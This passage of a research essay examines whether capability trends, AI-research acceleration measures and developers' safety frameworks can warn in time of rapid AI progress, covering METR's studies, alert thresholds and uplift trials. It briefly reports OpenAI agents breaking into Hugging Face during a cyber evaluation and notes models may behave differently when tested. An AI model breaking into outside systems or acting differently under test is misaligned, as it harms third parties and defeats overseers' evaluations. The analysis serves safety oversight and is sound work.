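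METR's test saturates in a different way. To locate the 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that are too hard for the model. If the model solves most of the longest tasks, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results nearly as well as one of 60. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, though it had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Three weeks later METR added Opus 4.6, whose upper limit was about 5.5 times its central estimate. Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved that estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

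On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The test therefore became imprecise when models first approached tasks that take a person two working days, which is also when a developer or government would most have wanted to know whether progress was speeding up.

Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers could take weeks off work to do one.

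Measuring at a stricter success rate delays the point at which models exhaust the tasks. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% level and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. Its horizon at 80% was about 4 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would take eight months to reach 16 hours, so the stricter measure would stay usable for roughly that much longer. Measuring at 99% would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

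Evaluators can also learn more from the tests they already have. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Evaluators can still use such tests with the paper's method, which compares solutions to easy questions. But the method's prediction error was three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science when the model's reasoning was hidden, and companies often withhold that reasoning from outsiders.

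METR has proposed a measure with no fixed ceiling. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each 1% gain in speed cost people about $2,500. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The score can keep rising as long as the contest entry can still be improved, but it covers only one kind of work, and METR calls the human cost very uncertain.

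METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update supplements the time horizon with a newer index, the MCI, and with diagnostics of the kind Fithian had recommended in October. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The update came more than six months after the notice about 16 hours. In the meantime, people relying on the chart could see that models were good, but not whether the pace of improvement had changed.

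### Cyberattacks, puzzles and expert forecasts

Trends in narrower skills underestimated the pace of progress by more. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. By the time it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026, the newest models had exceeded that trend as well. A security team would have expected models to complete tasks four times as long in 16 months under the first estimate and in a little over nine under the second. Both times, models improved faster than the trend predicted, and the institute could update the trend only after they had done so.

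The steepest rise came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported these scores for the best model:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March, at launch | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first and last scores are comparable because they come from the same standard harness, the software that shows a model the puzzle and carries out its moves. In March there was no trend to extend. After July there were two points. A straight line through the percentages gives a forecast of about 40% for 3 September. A straight line through the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which suits scores that start near zero, gives between 60% and 68%, depending on which day in March it starts. The log-odds forecast was right and could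 have been made six weeks ahead, but an analyst with only two points could not have known from them which line to use.

Changing the harness affected the score as much as several months of progress. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. A trend measured with one harness gives no warning of what the same model can do with another.

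Expert panels did not provide the missing warning. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI specialists and people with a strong forecasting record, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Nobody can check that forecast for years, so it is little evidence of whether the panel could warn of a jump next quarter. Only numerical forecasts with near dates can test that, and on these the panel has tended to be too cautious.

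### Loss across releases

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different series, the loss of each base model, measured before the later training that turns it into a product. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* gives the published values, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity. A developer can compute the loss long before release, and it doesn't saturate as exam scores do.

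The loss of the base model would not have given warning of the gains of 2025. GPT-5.2 came nearly three years after GPT-4 and can do far more, yet the two had almost the same loss. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning models, which the base model's loss does not measure. The loss fell again from GPT-5.3 onwards. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. OpenAI learned that this value mattered only after a model had reached it, just as Du and colleagues found their threshold of 2.2 in models that had already crossed it.

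Comparing models from different companies requires the same test text and tokenizer. Microsoft used the same ones as OpenAI, with OpenAI's permission, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, so the exact shape of its curve is uncertain.

### Do benchmark horizons overstate real work?

Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that these charts exaggerate both what AI can do and how fast it improves. He uses internal company data on research tasks that staff assigned to models. The 80% horizon, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had expected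 a gap, because an expert who knows a project works faster than a newcomer, but only of up to about tenfold. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts.

There are good reasons for a gap between benchmark results and performance on real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists features of METR's tasks that METR acknowledges: a computer can score all of them, none involves other agents, few limit resources, and few punish a mistake. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None of the models, including the two that led Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR's November update is further evidence of a gap. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations AI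 models designed for them were useful.

METR concedes much of this in its reply. It describes its tasks as cleaner than real work, compares a model to a new hire without context, and expects horizons in different kinds of work to vary by several orders of magnitude. But the trend can still be useful as a warning despite a gap in level. If real-work horizons are always a thirtieth of benchmark horizons, they double just as often and reach any given length about five doublings later. Naam's claim about growth is therefore a more serious objection than the gap in level.

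OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the source of his data, allows a rough check. From March to October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A straight line in log-odds through each month's two figures gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
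| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Two points a month is very little data, and the 80% values lie far below the range the figures cover. Still, the results reproduce Naam's finding and show its limits. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on benchmarks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Models got much better at long tasks they had usually failed, but kept failing some short ones.

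The horizon that matters for a warning depends on the danger. A company that wants an AI system to run its research unattended needs reliability, and Naam's figures suggest that reliability is coming more slowly than one would expect from the charts. An attacker who can easily try again may need only one success in several attempts. The 50% horizon is the better guide to that risk, and an even lower success rate could be enough for the attacker.

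## Is AI's contribution to AI research a warning of faster gains?

A trend across released models shows a speed-up only after it has begun. AI's contribution to AI research might give earlier warning, because it could cause the speed-up. If AI systems help researchers find better training methods sooner, later models should improve faster than earlier ones did. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

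### From faster research to faster gains

The argument has four steps:

1. A model takes over some research work, such as writing the code for an experiment.
2. Researchers complete more experiments each month.
3. The experiments lead to better training methods.
4. The next model improves more, and can take over more of the research.

AI can speed up research tasks without speeding up whole projects as much, because some experiments take a fixed time. A 30-day training run lasts 30 days however quickly someone wrote the code for it. Suppose the work that AI helps with takes up 55% of a project's time and the rest is waiting. If AI makes that work 12 times as fast, the project finishes 2.0 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, the project would finish only 2.2 times as fast. More experiments also need more computing power, and a better training method may achieve little without suitable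 data.

The later steps depend on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Let R be all the research a company has done so far, and let A be the efficiency of its AI software, with A = R^r. If AI does all the research and computing power keeps up, the amount of research per month is proportional to A. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take:

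- 9.5, 7.6 and 6.0 months if r is 1.5;
- 16, 22 and 29 months if r is 0.7.

Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from empirical evidence that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns and keep progress accelerating. Tom Cunningham and colleagues model the same question in a paper that METR introduced in July 2026 with a note called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The pace of progress could double once whether r is above or below 1, so a one-off doubling would not show whether progress will keep accelerating.

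### METR's study inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and about 15 interviews. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

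METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence as well, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks.

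The interval understates the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave values from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Ramez Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with the leaders, which would speed up its own progress without necessarily moving the frontier. That would fit Epoch AI's own index, on which the best public score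 rose no faster than its existing trend between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### What the unreleased models added

The estimate rose as newer models were added to the data. Anthropic had published its own estimates in system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Adding newer internal models raised the figure to 1.9.

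The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models by the codenames METR received. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees gained access to it, which put unreleased and released models on the same timeline.

The newer models help distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Suppose the index had been rising by 10 points a year, jumped by 5 points in April 2026, and then returned to its old pace. In the 12 months after October 2025, it would gain 15 points, or 1.5 times the gain at the old pace. Over 18 months, it would gain 20 points, compared with 15 at the old pace, or about 1.3 times as much. After a single jump, the estimate should therefore drift down as new models arrive, but Anthropic's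 went up. This is moderate evidence for a lasting change, though the three estimates may not have used identical methods.

The 1.5 estimate became available to outsiders in late September 2026, and the 1.9 estimate on 5 November. That was 11 to 13 months after the start of the period over which METR measures the faster pace.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, a subjective judgement it calls substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled, the other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as one of these causes, but better ideas, more staff and more spending on experiments remain possible.

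Interviewees emphasized different factors. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

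METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. This weakens the case that AI's contribution gave advance warning of that speed-up. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led under 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026, four months after the acceleration began by METR's dating.

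Engineers' code output changed earlier. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that code merged per engineer was steady from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. The rise may have come before the faster gains of late 2025, but data from one company and one speed-up are not enough to estimate how often such a rise would be a false alarm.

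### Why twelvefold productivity is weak evidence

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to report that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the result as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a gain in one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if AI makes 55% of the work in a research project 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only about twice as fast.

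People are also poor judges of their own speed-up. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that they had greatly overestimated how much it helped them. In a follow-up with later AI tools, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that new recruits took 4% less. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI tended to be missing from the experiment.

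Biased answers could still show the trend correctly if the bias stayed the same. Anthropic staff reported a median productivity gain of 2x with Opus 4.6 in February and an average of 4x with Mythos Preview. They later reported about 6x with Mythos 5 and then 12x in October. This sixfold rise in eight months is consistent with AI becoming more useful, but Anthropic collected the answers in different ways, and the respondents may have changed. Reported productivity also rose far more than the pace of progress on the index, so a developer could not convert one into the other.

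In a survey of 18 researchers, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. With so few respondents, one changed answer would shift the result by more than five percentage points. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic had used for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also argued that Anthropic's reasoning overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

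### How much research AI does

Two other indicators measure the research work itself. Anthropic's automation index estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The estimate reached 26% in August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so rating errors could affect the trend.

Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the choice of curve. If the share grows in a straight line from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, it reaches 50% in early 2027 and 90% near the end of that year. If the log-odds grow in a straight line instead, it reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% in early 2027. Even a correct forecast of the share would not be enough to predict the pace of progress, because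 the remaining human work may limit how fast research moves.

OpenAI's indicator is how often its models succeed at its own researchers' tasks. The first data, released in September, covered January to July 2026. A November update extended the series and revised the method. Naam reports that Google's data cover only one period, so they show no trend yet.

Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, and handing it to a model and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the model fails, the researcher does the whole task. At 23% success, OpenAI's earlier result on tasks of two to four hours, the average task would take about 2.6 hours, a speed-up of 1.1 times. At 46%, its later result, the average task would take just under two hours, a speed-up of 1.5 times. At 80%, the speed-up would be 3.2 times. A modest rise in the success rate could therefore speed up research more when the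 rate is already high than when it is low.

The OpenAI series uses real tasks, which makes it more relevant than a benchmark but harder to interpret. Researchers may assign harder tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Human intervention can also contribute to a success. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed it.

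The indicators measure different parts of the chain:

| Indicator | What it measures | Change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, Anthropic | Output of one activity | 8 times, 2024 to spring 2026 | Counts quantity |
| Self-reported productivity, Anthropic | Individual work | 2 times in February, 12 times in October 2026 | People judge their own speed badly |
| Automation index, Anthropic | Share of research that Claude leads | Under 1% to 26%, February to August 2026 | Claude models do the rating |
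| Task success, OpenAI | Real tasks of two to four hours | 23% to 46%, March to October 2026 | The mix of tasks can change |
| Slope of the AECI | Pace of capability gains | 1.9 times the earlier pace | Shows a speed-up only afterwards |

The first four could change before capabilities speed up, but nobody has established how large a speed-up follows from a given change in any of them. The AECI measures the speed-up directly and gives the least notice. It can still give some warning of later gains if faster progress produces models that speed up research further.

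### Has the danger point already passed?

Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of its research as an early warning, and the question is whether the pace has doubled. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

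METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. An Associated Press report published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' assessment and went further, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

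The evidence makes some acceleration likely, but it cannot establish whether the pace has doubled, because every range METR gives includes a factor of two. The estimates of 1.97 and 1.9 are both just below two, but their errors are many times larger than the gap. METR may also have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow, or if gains on automatically graded tasks don't carry over to messier work. METR may have underestimated it if growth has risen again recently, or if the index misses some of the models' real-world effects.

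Readers also cannot check how METR weighed the evidence. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

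Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR was concerned about. He promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood relative to its safety policy.

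The redactions matter most for predicting whether progress will accelerate further. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Outsiders cannot estimate whether r is above or below 1 without knowing how much research effort each improvement took, and Anthropic has not published those figures.

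## Do developers' own safety tests give warning in time?

Developers can test a model before anyone outside the company sees it, and can test directly for a dangerous capability instead of inferring it from a general trend. Their safety frameworks depend on such tests, and are published policies on when a model needs stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, most of which set dangerous capability levels and check test results against them.

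### An easier test and a lower alert level

Testing a model only on the dangerous task gives no warning, because a model that passes is already dangerous. Developers therefore also test models on easier tasks. In the update log for its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) mentions a 2024 autonomy test based on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that fails these tasks is unlikely to carry out a longer, harder operation without human help.

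A pass is harder to interpret. It means the easier test can no longer rule out that the model is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous, so the developer needs a harder test. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

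A developer can gain time by setting an alert level below the critical one and beginning to prepare safeguards when a model reaches it. The gap between the two levels, called the safety margin, has to cover the progress that models make before the next test.

### How wide the margin has to be

Capability on cybersecurity tasks doubles about every four months, by recent estimates. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, between tests held three months apart.

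Suppose the danger begins when a model can complete attacks that take a skilled person 16 hours. If the length of the attacks a model can complete grows 1.7-fold between tests, the alert level is 16 divided by 1.7, or about 9.4 hours. A model just below that level at one test will then be just below 16 hours at the next.

That margin leaves no time to respond, because the alarm could go off when the model is already at the critical level. The margin must also cover the time needed to run the tests and build safeguards. If the tests come every six months and the rest takes three, it has to cover nine months of progress:

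| Time to cover | Growth if the capability doubles every 4 months | Alert level | Growth if it doubles every 2 months | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 9.5 hours | 2.8 times | 5.7 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 5.7 hours | 8 times | 2 hours |
| 9 months | 4.8 times | 3.4 hours | 23 times | 42 minutes |

A developer who expects doubling every four months and wants the alert to cover nine months of growth would set it at 3.4 hours. If the doubling time then falls to two months, a model just below that level would reach 16 hours in about four and a half months, before the next six-monthly test.

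A sudden gain can also take a model from below the alert level to past the critical level between two tests. METR's estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released less than three months apart, differ by a factor of 2.25. The estimates are uncertain, but a real gain of that size would exceed a margin of 1.7. A wider margin protects against this but causes more false alarms, since progress may stall between the two levels.

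### The current rules

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows this design most closely. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets an alert threshold slightly below each. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached one of those levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capability thresholds but does not specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed them.

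| Developer and version | What raises the alarm | When the developer tests or reports | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | An alert threshold below each critical level | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model; checks for major changes after later training | An assessment of how close the model is, and a response plan |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | A test score suggesting High or Critical capability | Before each covered release; during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
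| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | A judgement based on all the evidence | A Risk Report every three to six months; extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models | A published explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks |

Google DeepMind's framework gives no figures for its alert thresholds and sets no fixed interval between tests. The company may test more often, or move the thresholds, if progress makes its safety buffer too small. It may also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. Updating the threshold is reasonable after a false alarm, but Google DeepMind itself decides whether the alarm was false. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also finds that the framework relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

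OpenAI's framework has no separate alert level below High, but it promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. Because OpenAI tests each covered model before release, its safety margin mainly has to allow for capabilities users might later draw out of that model, rather than for the next model's progress.

Some thresholds for AI research are met only after progress has sped up. OpenAI defines Critical self-improvement in two ways. One, which it labels a lagging indicator, is met when, for several months, generational improvements take a fifth as long as they did in 2024. Three months at that speed would equal 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI therefore pairs this definition with a leading indicator, an AI agent that does research better than people.

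Google DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research also requires that AI has already accelerated progress substantially. Anthropic counts a doubling that it observes or expects, so it can raise the alarm earlier. But it revised the definition in April and July 2026, and describes the threshold as difficult to put into practice.

### From fixed margins to judgement

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, called for testing models for warning signs of the next danger level and pausing training if those signs appeared before the required safeguards were ready. The tests were meant to leave a sixfold buffer before that level in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with gains from better algorithms.

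In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the three-month test interval with a rule to test after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training run. It had found that three months left too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because the science was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

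An example in Anthropic's current policy helps to judge the old sixfold buffer. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, or threefold in six months, which is within the buffer. If the rate of progress doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold a year, or ninefold in six months, which exceeds it.

Anthropic had also not fully met its own rule. It disclosed that one round of tests finished three days late, and that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and noted that numerical predictions might become necessary later. The three-day delay matters little, but because Anthropic relied on progress being smooth, the buffer was least dependable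 for sudden gains.

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current version sets no standard distance. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says the company can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic promises to delay development in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

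Google DeepMind's rules have changed in a similar direction. Google DeepMind (2024) originally planned to test often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* added that if safeguards were not ready when a model reached an alert level, the company would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing. Version 3.1 requires a response plan instead. It also adds lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm, including one for biological and similar weapons, so some safeguards now apply earlier.

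OpenAI removed the Low and Medium ratings from its framework in 2025 because they had played no part in its decisions. As a result, the public ratings don't show a model's progress towards High.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

A test with many steps can reveal progress before a model completes the whole task. The UK AI Security Institute uses a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and Claude Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete all 32.

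Opus 4.6 would have looked like a failure if the test had counted only complete attacks, but the step count showed that it could already carry out much of an attack. An alert set at 16 steps would have gone off before any model completed the attack, though that threshold is easy to choose in hindsight. The alert would also have given little warning, because Mythos Preview followed Opus 4.6 within a few months.

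The average number of steps completed was also a poor guide to when a model would finish the whole attack. If every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt, a model that averages 16 of the 32 steps succeeds at each step about 95.3% of the time. It would finish the attack in about 22% of attempts (0.953^32) and have a 91% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts.

No model before Mythos Preview completed all the steps, so some of the later ones were probably much harder than the earlier ones. A developer could test models on the later steps directly by starting them with the earlier steps already completed.

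### OpenAI's cyber rating in 2026

OpenAI's rating of its models' cybersecurity capabilities went from High to Critical in about seven months. A model is rated High if it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI also has an alternative criterion for each rating.

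In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still unreleased. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, reported preliminary evidence of Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, according to its post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model two days later.

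The February rating could have given about seven months' warning. But OpenAI defined High as a danger level in its own right, not as a forecast of when Critical would arrive. A single case also can't show how often a Critical rating would follow a High one within a year.

The August tests gave much less notice. OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. By then Astra already existed and may have had the capability, so for its developers the result was closer to an estimate of its current abilities than a forecast. The public had 27 days between the announcement and the start of the release.

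That was enough time to restrict what outsiders could do. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit Astra's most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers. But OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting further development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the response to Critical capabilities was still unsettled. A warning is less useful if the developer still has to work out its response when the warning comes.

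Tests before release also can't prevent harm that occurs during testing. METR reported in August that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. OpenAI treats that incident as separate from the evidence about Astra. Both concerned models inside the company, where a test just before release comes too late.

### Slow trials in biology

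Safety tests for biological weapons measure how much a model helps a person, which usually requires an experiment with human participants. OpenAI's 2024 early-warning study examined whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological threat, and the model apparently did not help much.

A randomised trial published in 2026 tested something closer to the real danger by having novices do laboratory work with or without AI help. Those with AI help did no better on the main measure. This is better evidence about practical ability than a planning exercise, because someone can have a correct plan and still fail in the laboratory. But the trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show what the models of late 2026 can do for a novice.

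These results may mean that earlier alarms about biology were false, or just early. Anthropic, for example, maintains protections to stop models from helping people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models to find out whether such an alarm was early.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring the uplift ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. They argue that existing studies, including OpenAI's, had too few participants, and that a study should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold uplift.

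If 5% of unaided novices complete a laboratory task, a trial needs about 76 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise to 25% among aided novices, and about 715 to detect a rise to 10%. With 76 per group, a rise from 5% to 10% would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in five. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the study was large enough to exclude a dangerous effect.

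The tasks also have to be safe, so researchers use harmless substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that performance on the substitute predicts performance on similar tasks, for example with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. That threshold is low, since it allows up to three quarters of the variation to go unexplained. Researchers cannot ethically test whether the substitute also predicts performance on the dangerous task itself.

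Because human trials take months, Vaccaro and colleagues also propose predicting uplift from a new model's benchmark scores. Developers would run a full trial when the prediction passes a set level, and otherwise only as a spot check. This would give earlier warning, but fitting the prediction formula requires many comparable trials, and a new model could help people in ways the benchmarks don't measure.

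### Why tests understate what a model can do

A developer's test shows the minimum a model can do, because someone else may get better results from the same model. This difference is called the elicitation gap. In its review of 2024, Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N, which means generating several answers and keeping the best, but it judged the risk of seriously underestimating its models to be low.

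For some tasks, best-of-N alone makes a large difference. A model that succeeds at 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A developer who scores single attempts would report the 5% rate, even though an attacker who can recognise a success and retry without penalty would have a 40% chance of success within ten attempts.

The software around a model, called its harness, can matter as much. Changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles by 37 percentage points. We can't infer from puzzles how large the gap is for cyberattacks or biology.

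Further training can also widen the gap, since fine-tuning on a task can bring out an ability in models that score at chance when prompted. The emergence law is based on this effect. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

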